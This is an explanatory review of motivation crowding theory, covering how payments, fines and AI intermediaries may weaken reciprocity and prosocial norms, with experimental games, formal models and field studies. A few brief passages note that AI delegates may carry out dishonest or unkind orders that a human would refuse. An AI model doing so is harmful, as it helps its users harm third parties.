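# Can AI Intermediaries Crowd Out Reciprocity and Prosocial Norms?

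## What do crowding out, reciprocity and AI intermediary mean?

Crowding out occurs when an outside incentive or control reduces people's own willingness to help or to return help. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with payments and fines. Newer experiments test whether AI systems can have a similar effect. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people in an exchange, as a judge, adviser, delegate, helper or replacement for a person.

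Suppose Maria reads official letters for her neighbour Tom, who finds them hard to follow, and nobody pays her. Her *intrinsic motivation* is her willingness to do this for its own sake or because it seems right, without outside reward or pressure. In their survey of the evidence, *Motivation Crowding Theory*, Frey and Jegen (2000) use the psychologist Edward Deci's description of an intrinsically motivated person as someone who receives "no apparent reward except the activity itself". They apply the term to duty as well as pleasure, so it covers a taxpayer's honesty and a donor's altruism. It also covers envy and vengeance, so intrinsic motivation is not always worth protecting.

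Maria's neighbours would think it odd if she refused, because they hold a *prosocial norm*, a shared expectation that people help, share, cooperate or tell the truth at some cost to themselves. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, divide a norm into empirical expectations, about what others do, and injunctive expectations, about what others think one ought to do. The two can differ. For example, tenants in a building may all agree that everyone ought to sweep the stairs but expect that nobody will, and cooperation then tends to decline.

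*Reciprocity* means helping those who help and withholding help from those who withhold it, even at some loss to oneself. It is direct when Tom repairs Maria's bicycle because she reads his letters for him. It is indirect when a neighbour Maria has never helped carries her shopping because she has heard what Maria does for Tom. Punishment can also be indirect. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, describe experiments in which a bystander can spend her own money to reduce the earnings of someone who shared too little with a third person.

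Maria also takes her turn at cleaning the courtyard, as long as she expects the other tenants to take theirs. That makes her a *conditional cooperator*, a person who contributes to a common good if she expects others to.

Now Tom starts to pay Maria 15 dollars a letter. Standard economics predicts that she will read at least as many letters as before because the reward has gone up, which is called the relative price effect. But the money may also change how she sees the favour. If it weakens her own wish to help, it has *crowded out* her motivation. Both effects can occur at once, so Maria may read more letters while caring less about Tom's troubles, and the loss of motivation may become apparent only when he stops paying. Frey and Jegen give the example of children whose parents pay them to mow the lawn. Once the children expect money, they mow only when paid, and they can become reluctant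 to do other chores for free too.

An outside incentive or tool can also strengthen such motivation, which is called *crowding in*. Frey and Jegen describe a patient who neglected her blood-pressure pills despite her doctor's repeated warnings, but began taking them when a new doctor asked what time of day she thought was best. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found crowding in less common than crowding out.

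A year later Tom hands the letters to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It explains each letter and sends the reply. Maria stops helping, but she may be as willing as ever. If so, this is *substitution*, which means doing less of something because nobody needs it any more, with the motive unchanged. An observer cannot tell substitution from crowding out until the agent fails and Tom asks Maria for help again.

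Economists use "crowding out" for both. When people give less to a charity because the government now subsidises it, many economists call that crowding out too, even though, as Frey and Jegen point out, the donors' preferences have not changed.

### Where the idea came from

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood undermines the values behind donation and so makes people less willing to donate. Frey and Jegen judged that he had no serious evidence. The leading economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed the book and saw no reason why a higher price should not bring in more blood.

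Psychologists did have evidence from laboratory experiments. In the early 1970s, Deci and others found that people who had been paid for an activity were less likely to take it up afterwards than people who had not. Names for the effect included the hidden cost of reward, overjustification and the corruption effect. Judging by the lack of cross-references, the psychologists and Titmuss's readers took little notice of each other.

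The Swiss economist Bruno Frey gave the effect its present name. *Intrinsic Motivation in Economics* (Romaniuc, 2016), a history that draws on correspondence with Frey, reports that psychologists at a regular meeting in Austria alerted him to the harm that rewards can do. When he raised the matter on a visit to the University of Chicago in the mid-1980s, George Stigler thought it "ridiculous" and the assistant professors advised him to read an economics textbook. Only Gary Becker encouraged him. The term already appears in the title of Frey's *How Intrinsic Motivation is Crowded out and in* (1994), although some accounts date it to 1997, the year *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) presented crowding out as the only effect that systematically works against the relative price effect.

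Frey widened the psychologists' claim to include rules and penalties as well as rewards, and he allowed that all of these could strengthen intrinsic motivation as well as weaken it. His version readily applies to some uses of AI. A program that scores a worker's output and triggers a penalty, for example, is an outside control like any other. Tom's agent is a harder case because it neither rewards nor threatens Maria. Applying the term "crowding out" to it is therefore an analogy, and experiments have to show whether the analogy holds.

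### Five roles for an AI intermediary

In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan listed four roles in which both people and machines can influence ethical behaviour: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. They were more worried about partners and delegates, because these may let people profit from unethical acts while feeling good about themselves. Their list was designed for corruption, so helping and reciprocity call for a slightly different one that includes machines that grade people and machines that settle matters between them.

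An AI *judge* evaluates someone's work or conduct. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams with an award at stake worked under a manager whom the researchers presented as human or AI.

An *adviser* recommends something and leaves the choice to the person. Tom might ask a chatbot whether he owes Maria a present.

A *delegate* makes or carries out a decision on someone's behalf, as when a seller lets an AI agent haggle with buyers. Delegating to a machine can make dishonesty easier, since it may follow instructions that a human delegate would refuse.

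A *manager of a shared situation* guides what happens between people who would otherwise have to work it out themselves. Yasseri and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robot cars and had to coordinate over many rounds. The experimenters varied how much the cars braked and steered on their own.

A *replacement* takes the place of a person someone would otherwise have dealt with. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, groups of three people played a game with a fourth player that was a simple program. Some groups were told that this player was human, and others that it was an AI.

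One system can have several of these roles. Tom's agent is both his delegate and Maria's replacement, and it may affect Tom and Maria differently. He no longer needs a favour, while she loses the chance to do him one and perhaps the bicycle repairs too.

The meaning of reciprocity is less clear when the partner is a machine. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return them. People may expect a machine to cooperate but feel little duty to cooperate in return. So if a player matches a machine's contributions, that does not show that she feels obliged to.

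### The games that researchers use

Much of the evidence comes from short games for real money.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a passive second player. Most people give something, although a purely selfish player would give nothing. Researchers usually interpret the gift as altruism, but Bartoš and Levely note that the giver may also be following a norm or may dislike inequality.

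In the *trust game*, an investor sends any part of her money to a trustee, the experimenter typically triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The amount sent stands for trust and the amount returned for trustworthiness. According to a meta-study that Bartoš and Levely cite, investors send half their money on average and trustees return about 37% of what they receive. At that rate, an investor who sends 10 dollars gets back about 11.

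The *gift exchange game* imitates a job. An employer offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it chooses how hard to work. Working harder costs the worker more, and the employer cannot enforce effort, so researchers treat greater effort in response to higher wages as reciprocity.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

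The *public goods game* extends the same conflict to a group. In the version of Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, each of four players has 20 tokens and may put any number into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens to a project that reaches *G* tokens in all therefore earns

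20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But if three contribute everything and one keeps her tokens, she earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 on balance, while the group as a whole receives 1.6.

Fischbacher and colleagues used this game to count conditional cooperators. They asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution of the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half of them gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and six gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further. Most conditional cooperators also gave somewhat less than the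 others' average. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is why contributions usually decline when groups play repeatedly, since the average falls from round to round if everyone aims a little below it.

Conditional cooperators base their contributions on what they expect others to contribute. If introducing an AI system leads them to expect less from the people around them, they will contribute less, even though they would still respond to any given level of generosity as they did before.

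### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that payment or AI "crowds out" helping can mean any of three things:

1. Helping falls while the payment or the machine is present.
2. The fall persists after the payment or the machine has gone.
3. The norm itself changes, so that people come to think differently about what others do and what they owe each other.

A decline in helping while the machine is present is the easiest kind to observe but the weakest evidence about motives, because it also occurs when people use the machine's help instead of each other's. The decline is more informative when people still need help from others and do not get it.

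To show that an effect persists, researchers have to remove the payment or machine and compare the people who had it with people who never did. Harm can appear then even if everything went well before. Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011), in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, give the example of an incentive for learning to read, which may get a child reading now but make the child less likely to enjoy books and seek them out later in life. Bowles and Polania-Reyes name mechanisms that would fit either a passing or a lasting effect. An incentive can frame a situation in a way that suggests how to behave, and that frame may disappear with the incentive. An incentive can also affect how people learn new preferences, and those preferences would probably last.

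Measuring norm change requires asking about people's expectations as well as counting helpful acts. A public goods experiment by Lapinski et al. (2017) comes close to this. It found that a financial incentive could weaken the influence of perceptions of others' behaviour on what participants did, and that this effect continued after the incentive ended. The norm had less influence on behaviour, which can happen without a change in what people believe the norm is. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) models a society of altruists and egoists who all care about social approval. In the model, withdrawing a payment does not restore the norm to contribute and may lower contributions further. This shows that lasting damage is possible under the model's assumptions, but not that it happens in real communities.

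Mutzner and colleagues measured an outcome for each of the three claims in one session. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups that included the program, labelled as either human or AI. Each participant then made a single prisoner's dilemma choice, supposedly with another member of the same group. Afterwards they rated how socially appropriate it was to contribute various amounts, from nothing to everything, and reported what they expected of others. The AI label made no detectable difference at any stage, and the researchers could rule out an effect on contributions larger than 5 tokens out of 100. But they compared only labels. Every group contained a program, and participants saw the group's total, not who had given what. The study therefore didn't test a situation like Maria's, in which an AI visibly takes over what one person used to do for another.

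## Why might payment or automation weaken the wish to help?

Economists and psychologists have proposed four main reasons why Maria might care less about reading Tom's letters once he pays her. She may feel that the choice is no longer hers. Other people may stop seeing her as generous. The offer may reveal what Tom thinks of her or of the job. Or the favour may become a trade, which has different rules. All four reasons come from research on rewards, fines and supervision, none of which closely matches one thing a machine can do.

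### Loss of autonomy

The oldest explanation is cognitive evaluation theory, from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. People want to feel competent and to decide for themselves what they do, and an activity they take up freely satisfies both wishes. A reward that depends on doing the activity can weaken that satisfaction. Maria used to read the letters because she chose to. If she comes to see the 15 dollars as what makes her do it, the reading feels less like her own choice and she loses interest. This can happen even if she thinks no worse of Tom. Bowles and Polania-Reyes note that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines have very similar effects on people who enjoy a task.

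Praise should not weaken motivation in this way, because it makes people feel competent without pushing them. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and found roughly this pattern. Rewards for simply doing a task lowered people's later willingness to take it up in their free time by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards for doing it well lowered it by 0.28, while positive feedback raised it. An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce (1994) had found minimal harm from rewards. *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education* (2001) rejects that result as seriously flawed, but the critics include the founders of the theory behind this prediction. Much of this research also concerns puzzles and drawing, which people do for fun, so the findings may not apply to a favour for a neighbour.

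An AI system could reduce people's autonomy by directing them. If an app assigned Maria to Tom every Tuesday and timed her, helping him would no longer be her own choice. A translation tool that she opens when she is stuck would leave that choice with her and might make her feel more competent.

### A spoiled signal of generosity

People like to look generous, both to others and to themselves. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) builds a model on this, in which a person does a good deed because she cares about it, wants any reward that comes with it, and wants the reputation. Observers see the deed and the reward but have to guess the mix of motives.

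As long as nobody pays Maria, her reading is good evidence that she is kind. Once Tom pays, she may be kind or she may want the money. In the simplest case, where generosity and love of money are unrelated, the weight that observers give to a deed as evidence of generosity is

1 / (1 + *y*² × *σ*ₘ² / *σ*ᵍ²),

where *y* is the rate of reward, *σ*ₘ measures how widely people differ in their love of money, and *σ*ᵍ how widely they differ in generosity. If they differ equally in both, the weight is 1 without a reward, 1/2 at a reward of 1 and 1/5 at a reward of 2. Observers also begin to suspect greed.

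A reward therefore draws in some people who want the money and drives away some who wanted to look generous. If more leave than join, total help falls. Bénabou and Tirole show that this happens only when people care enough about their reputation, and only over a certain range of rewards. Beyond that range, a bigger reward increases help, as standard economics predicts.

Helping also does more for a person's reputation when more people see it, although observers may suspect that the person is helping for show. Even when no one is watching, payment can obscure Maria's motives from herself. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so she may later judge her character by her deeds, which is harder to do if she was paid for them.

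### Distrust and bad news

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) argues that the helper also draws conclusions about the person who offers the reward. Suppose Tom knows that a stack of letters from the tax office is on its way and that they will be dreadful to read. He fears that Maria will give up, so he offers her money. Maria wonders why he is suddenly paying and concludes that the job must be worse than it looked. That conclusion offsets some of the money's effect on her willingness to read. When Tom stops paying, she still believes the job is bad. This is why a reward can have a weak effect while it lasts and a harmful one afterwards.

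Maria may also conclude that Tom doubts her ability or commitment. Bowles and Polania-Reyes describe an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which an employer could impose a minimum output on a worker. In interviews afterwards, most workers agreed that imposing it was a sign of distrust. They were right, since the employers who imposed a minimum expected considerably less of them.

This explanation works only if Tom knows something that Maria does not and is more inclined to pay when the news is bad. If he is more inclined to pay a helper he thinks highly of, his offer is a compliment and can increase her motivation. Bénabou and Tirole expect the problem to be greater in education or in new occupations than in fairly standard jobs, where workers already know what the work involves.

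They extend the argument to help itself, which can lower the recipient's self-esteem and make him dependent. The same could be true of help from a machine, but only if somebody chose to bring the machine in, because the recipient draws the inference from that choice. Maria may well learn something about Tom's opinion of her if he buys an AI agent the week after she misreads a letter, but not if the landlord installs one in every flat.

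### From favour to trade

The anthropologist Alan Fiske sorts relationships into communal, egalitarian, authoritarian and market ones, each with its own rules of behaviour. It would be rude of Maria to ask a neighbour what she gets for reading a letter, but in a market it is normal to ask, and to stop if the pay is too low. Bowles and Polania-Reyes argue that people can take an incentive as a cue that market rules now apply.

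Thomas Schelling, who worked on the White House staff in the early 1950s, recalled that Friday meetings often ran late into the evening and nobody objected when the chairman proposed continuing the next morning. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The staff may have begun to treat their weekends as something to sell, or the chairman may simply have been reluctant to run up the overtime bill.

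Firmer evidence comes from a study of fifteen societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to American students. Participants played the dictator game and later a version in which an onlooker could pay to fine a stingy giver. Gifts rose significantly in only two of the societies and fell in four, although the threat of a fine should have increased them. In the plain game, followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23% more than people without a world religion. Once fines were possible, this difference shrank to 7% of its original size, while the giver's economic needs mattered much more. Bowles and Polania-Reyes infer that the fine made religious teaching seem irrelevant. However, everyone played the plain game first, so the order of play may account for part of the change.

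How people interpret a reward depends on its form. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that T-shirts, gift cards and time off work increased blood donations in several countries, and suggests that donors may see such rewards as thanks rather than payment. But a machine might make a favour feel like a trade even without money. If Tom's agent logged every letter Maria read and proposed a favour of equal value in return, the two of them might start tracking what they owe each other.

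### Why pay and motivation may not add up

Economists usually assume that the effects of pay and goodwill add together. If Maria would read six letters out of kindness, and someone with no kindness would read five for the money, then Maria should read eleven if paid. Bowles and Polania-Reyes call this the separability assumption. It fails if pay changes how much her kindness contributes, for any of the four reasons above.

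A small version of their model shows what follows. Let *a* be the amount of help Maria gives. Each unit brings her *s* in pay and *m* in motivation, meaning the value she places on helping for its own sake. Helping costs her *c* × *a*²/2 in effort, so each further unit is more tiring than the last. The next unit costs her *c* × *a*, and she stops where that equals what it brings, *s* + *m*. Therefore

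*a* = (*s* + *m*) / *c*.

Bowles and Polania-Reyes describe two ways that pay can reduce *m*. In categorical crowding out, being paid at all reduces *m*, regardless of the amount. In marginal crowding out, the loss grows with the amount. As an illustration, suppose that *c* is 1 and Maria's *m* is 6 without pay. Any payment cuts *m* by 2, and each unit of pay cuts it by a further 0.5. In the last two rows, a machine brings no pay but halves the cost of effort and lowers *m* to 3.5.

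| Situation | Cost *c* | Pay *s* | Motivation *m* | Help *a* | Help if *m* had stayed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pay of 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Pay of 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Pay of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Pay of 5 withdrawn, *m* does not recover | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Machine present | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 12 |
| Machine withdrawn, *m* does not recover | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

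With a payment of 1, Maria helps less than she would for nothing. A payment of 4 seems to make no difference, although her motivation has fallen by two thirds. With a payment of 5, she helps more than she did for nothing, but less than the 11 units she would have given had her motivation not fallen. Bowles and Polania-Reyes warn against the common mistake of concluding from a positive effect that no crowding out has occurred. The right comparison is with what pay would have achieved if motivation had stayed the same, which many experiments cannot measure.

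In their model, the loss is also proportional to the motivation a person starts with. A neighbour who doesn't care about Tom has no motivation to lose, so she gives no help without pay and 5 units for a payment of 5. Payment therefore narrows the gap between Maria's help and this neighbour's from 6 units to 1.5, and an onlooker would have trouble telling which of them cares.

How much Maria helps after Tom stops paying depends on whether *m* recovers. She may go straight back to 6 units because the payment was only a temporary cue, or she may have changed for good. The table's figure of 1.5 is the worst case. In the long-term field studies that IZA World of Labor reviews, blood donors gave no less after a reward ended than before it began.

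Payment may have a lasting effect on the wish to help by changing what people learn about each other. Bowles and Polania-Reyes describe a model, developed by Bowles and Sung-Ha Hwang, in which people acquire values partly by adopting those that seem common. Where payment is widespread, onlookers mistake kind acts for paid ones. They then underestimate how many people are kind, which makes them less likely to become kind themselves. As of 2012, no experiment had been able to test this mechanism.

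The machine in the table might be a translation tool that lets Maria read each letter with half the effort. She feels less proud of the result and perhaps less needed, so her motivation drops to 3.5. Yet she now gives 7 units of help instead of 6, so she appears more helpful. She would also give 7 units if her motivation had stayed at 6 and the tool had saved her only about a seventh of the effort. Output alone therefore cannot show whether her motivation fell. If the tool breaks and she drops to 3.5 units, her motivation has fallen. If she returns to 6, it either never fell or fell only while she had the tool.

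The formula leaves out how much help Tom needs. If his own agent answers every letter, Maria gives no help because of substitution, whatever the value of *m*.

### Four channels particular to machines

A machine could make people less willing to help in at least four ways, even if it neither pays nor threatens anyone. Three of them resemble mechanisms in the theory of incentives.

*Effort no longer signals care.* Tom values a handwritten page of explanation partly because it took Maria an hour. If an AI system can produce the page in seconds, he learns much less about her from it. This resembles the spoiled signal, except that the machine removes the effort instead of adding another possible motive for it, as a payment does. In Bénabou and Tirole's signalling model, the credit that each unit of help earns is proportional to the effort it takes. If a machine halves that effort for everyone,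 each unit also earns half the credit, so people help as much for the sake of reputation as before. Making help easier is therefore no threat to helping as long as everyone knows how much effort it took.

Automation is more likely to weaken the wish to help when nobody can tell who used the machine. Tom then has to give Maria less credit for every page he receives, including the ones she wrote by hand, and she may stop making the effort. This goes beyond what Bénabou and Tirole prove, but it follows their reasoning. To test it, researchers could let some helpers prove that they did the work themselves. If substitution alone explained the drop in helping, this proof should make no difference. If helpers who can prove their work do more than those who cannot, for people who need the help equally, then the others were helping less because they could not show their effort.

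*No person sees the deed.* When a machine receives the help or handles the exchange, there may be no one present who would think better of Maria for being kind. In theoretical terms, her deed is less visible. Bénabou and Tirole cite a similar case to the machine in the table, a Swiss reform studied by Patricia Funk. Switzerland introduced voting by post, which made voting easier but also meant that neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell. Bénabou and Tirole do not count this as crowding out, because people had lost their audience but no incentive had changed the meaning of voting.

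A machine may also give people an excuse not to help. In the signalling model, refusing to help brings more shame when valid excuses are rare, and "the agent could have done it" is an excuse available to everyone. Researchers could test this by keeping the machine and making public who still helps. Because publicity tends to increase helping even without a machine, they would need a second group without one for comparison. If publicity closes the gap between the groups, people with the machine were helping less because others no longer saw whether they helped. Publicity would not restore helping if people had stopped only because they weren't needed.

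*It is easier to be unkind or dishonest through a machine than face to face.* The person only gives an instruction or fails to object. This partly resembles the self-image motive in incentive theory. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could avoid finding out how their choices affected others. Many who otherwise acted generously chose not to know and then behaved selfishly. The researchers compare this to a firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank. A machine that works out the details itself lets its user stay similarly ignorant. As studies of cheating through machines show, it can also carry out orders a human would refuse, which removes another obstacle.

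In this case, people may wish to be kind as much as ever but find it less painful to ignore that wish. An experiment that includes a victim can easily rule out substitution, because the person being cheated needs honesty just as much whether or not a machine is involved. Researchers can test whether moral cost is the reason by varying how plainly people must state what they want. If it is, dishonesty should fall when people have to spell out the dishonest act or see whom it harmed.

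*There is no shared problem to solve.* Suppose two tenants want the building's only washing machine on Saturday mornings. They argue, then agree to alternate, and after a few weeks each has learned that the other will keep to the arrangement. If a scheduling program assigns the slots from the start, they never quarrel, but neither ever gives way or sees the other do so. The experiment with remotely driven robot cars puts pairs of people in a similar position.

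The theory of incentives assumes there is an occasion for helping and describes what happens to the motive. It has no real counterpart to the scheduling program, which removes the occasion itself. The closest idea is Hwang and Bowles's, that people learn their values from what they see around them. But in their model an incentive misleads people about the kindness they observe, whereas the scheduling program leaves them no kindness to observe.

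To find out whether this does any harm, researchers would have to switch the program off and compare the tenants, over several weeks or rounds, with pairs who never had it. If the tenants take turns just as well straight away, the program was only a substitute. If they do badly at first and then catch up, they either lacked practice or did not know what to expect of each other. Asking each tenant beforehand what the other will do would help distinguish these explanations. If they know how to take turns and expect the other to cooperate, but still refuse to give way, their willingness has weakened.

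## Does paying people make them less willing to help?

Payment can weaken the wish to help, but in most field studies it has not reduced how much people help. In a few well-known studies, people behaved less considerately with a small payment or fine than with none. Later studies of real rewards, such as gifts for blood donors, mostly found that the rewards increased helping. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers counted helpful acts while the reward was on offer, and others watched what people did for free once it had gone.

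### Fines and small payments

In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, which they had picked at random, posted a notice that parents would pay 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and a parking fine was 75. Twelve weeks later the centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had one. Averaging the published counts for each centre gives the following numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

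| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high. The paper's title suggests that parents came to see the teacher's time as something they could buy, as in the shift from favour to trade. (The teachers got none of the money, which went to the owner.) But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's motives change. At first, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and it might even have expelled their child. Once the fine appeared, they had reason to think that nothing worse would follow, so they tried coming late more often. This fits both the gradual rise over the first three or four weeks and the continued lateness after the fine ended, since parents still knew how mild the centre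 was. If this explanation is right, the parents lost their fear of the manager, and their consideration for the teacher may never have changed.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care story to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness they predicted and did not change how they judged lateness, although the "price" explanation implies that it should. But saying you would be on time is easier than being on time, so this result casts more doubt on the explanation than on the original counts of late parents.

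The evidence on small payments is cleaner. Several times a year, Israeli high-school students go door to door in pairs to collect for causes such as cancer research. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) offered some pairs 1% of what they collected (2 shekels between them if they collected 200), some 10% and others nothing. The unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, the pairs offered 10% collected 219, and the pairs offered 1% collected 154, 36% less than the unpaid pairs.

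The same researchers found a similar drop in a task that helped nobody. They gave 160 students a 50-question test and paid them nothing, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, on top of a fee for attending. Students on 0.1 shekels did worse than those who earned nothing per answer, while the two higher rates improved performance. A tiny payment may therefore discourage effort in general, not just generosity, perhaps because people take it as a sign that their effort is worth very little. Few people foresee this. Another 53 students were each promised 1 shekel for every correct answer their partner gave, and could choose to give the partner a tenth of it. The vast majority did, giving up money for what was probably a worse performance.

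A larger study has since reproduced the charity result. Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, assigned 245 pairs of high-school students to collect for charity for no reward, for 1%, for 10%, or for public recognition together with a reminder of how important the task was. They told the students that the researchers would pay the commission, so no one had to worry about taking money from the sick. Pairs on 1% again collected less than unpaid pairs, and pairs who received recognition collected more than all the others. Both studies measured collections only while the offer stood, so they show that students helped less when payment was offered, but not what they would have done the following year.

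A payment can also weaken people's concern for the cause while increasing the number who help. Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people to accept uncomfortable electric shocks in return for a donation of up to $20 to a charity of their choice. In one phase they could also earn up to $10 for themselves. People accepted more shocks as their own pay rose, although $2 sometimes made no difference or even lowered acceptance. But once they were earning money, the size of the donation influenced them less. A charity that counted only volunteers would have missed this change. The numbers are rough because the sample was small, but each person made 210 choices, so the comparison between paid and unpaid choices is more reliable than the sample size suggests.

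### Nuclear waste, blood and vaccines

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found the sharpest drop in willingness to help when they interviewed 305 residents of a Swiss village in 1993. The village was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository, and about 51% of those interviewed said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that every resident would receive several thousand dollars a year in compensation, only 25% said so. A higher offer changed almost nobody's mind (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997).

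Residents may have seen the compensation as a bribe to do what they had considered a civic duty. They may also have inferred that anything worth so much compensation must be dangerous, although few made that connection when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked them. Or they may not have wanted to tell an interviewer that money could persuade them. IZA World of Labor cites this survey among the studies in which people may have given the answer they thought society approved of.

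The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the experiment that revived Titmuss's claim about blood. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, whether they would take the health examination required of new donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed for 50 kronor, or about $7. When women could give the 50 kronor to a children's cancer charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men. The charity option let women show that they were not doing it for the money, so the result suggests that they objected to taking money for a good deed, as the theory of spoiled signals predicts. But each of the three groups had fewer than a hundred students, men and women combined, and the researchers measured agreement to an examination, not blood donated.

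In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed donations at nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered gifts. They also ran a field experiment in which they varied the gifts. Gifts increased donations, and more valuable gifts increased them more. The share of people the Red Cross had to turn away did not rise, contrary to Titmuss's fear that payment would attract donors with unsafe blood.

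The total gain was smaller than it looked at any one drive. According to IZA World of Labor, some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward, and others changed the date of their donation to get the gift. This displacement is not crowding out, since these people gave blood anyway, but it means a local experiment can overstate how much a reward adds.

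To explain why a small reward attracted donors in Ohio but put off women in Gothenburg, IZA World of Labor points out that the American donors were already used to such gifts and received them just for turning up, while the Swedish students faced an unfamiliar offer of cash. It also attributes much of the conflict in this literature to method, because studies that found harm mostly relied on what people said or on participants who knew that researchers were watching them. This is a fair criticism of the nuclear waste survey, but not of the studies in which day-care parents actually came late and charity collectors brought back less money.

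Payment for vaccination provides a stronger test because researchers could combine random assignment with official health records. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) offered some Swedes 200 kronor, about $24, for a first dose. The offer raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 72%. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Florian Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested for the harm that crowding-out theory predicts. They report that the offer did not reduce people's later vaccinations, trust, moral behaviour or belief that the vaccine was safe, and they could rule out even small negative effects. Telling Americans about their own states' payment schemes did no harm either.

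Johnny Huynh, Corey Jacinto and James Huynh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, using a priming experiment, in which researchers expose people to a cue and measure how they respond. The Swedish evidence is more convincing on behaviour because it includes whether people got vaccinated. But vaccination also protects the person who gets it, so it involves less generosity than giving blood, and there may have been less generosity for the payment to crowd out.

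### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, seem to contradict each other on this question, mainly because they measure different outcomes at different times.

Psychologists usually measure motivation after the reward has ended. In a typical experiment, some participants earn money for solving puzzles and others solve them for nothing. The experimenter then leaves the room and records how long each person keeps playing. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, described in the previous section, found that rewards reduced this free-choice activity. Participants' self-reported interest in the task fell by less than half as much, about 0.15 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part and 0.17 when it was for finishing.

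The finding has held up in newer data. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments. Free-choice activity fell by 0.42 standard deviations when people were rewarded for taking part, 0.48 when they were rewarded for finishing, and 0.24 when they were rewarded for doing well. Surprise rewards had no clear effect, and neither did rewards that people received whether or not they did the task. The damage therefore seems to come from doing a task in order to get a reward, as cognitive evaluation theory predicts, rather than from money itself.

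The effect on people's reported interest in the task was again less negative. In Lehtivuori's data, reported interest fell by 0.16 when people were rewarded for taking part and rose by 0.11 when they were rewarded for doing well. Someone who stops playing with a puzzle but still calls it interesting may have lost motivation without noticing, or may feel that the puzzle was a job and the job is over, which is a much milder change.

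Lehtivuori also examined 42 samples of employees, with different results. Performance pay was almost unrelated to intrinsic motivation at work overall (a correlation of 0.05). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees felt the pay was meant to control them, while base salary had a correlation of 0.19 with intrinsic motivation. Employees in these studies answered questions about their jobs in general while the pay continued, whereas laboratory researchers tested interest in one task just after a reward had ended. The employee studies are also observational, and people who enjoy their work may rise to better-paid positions.

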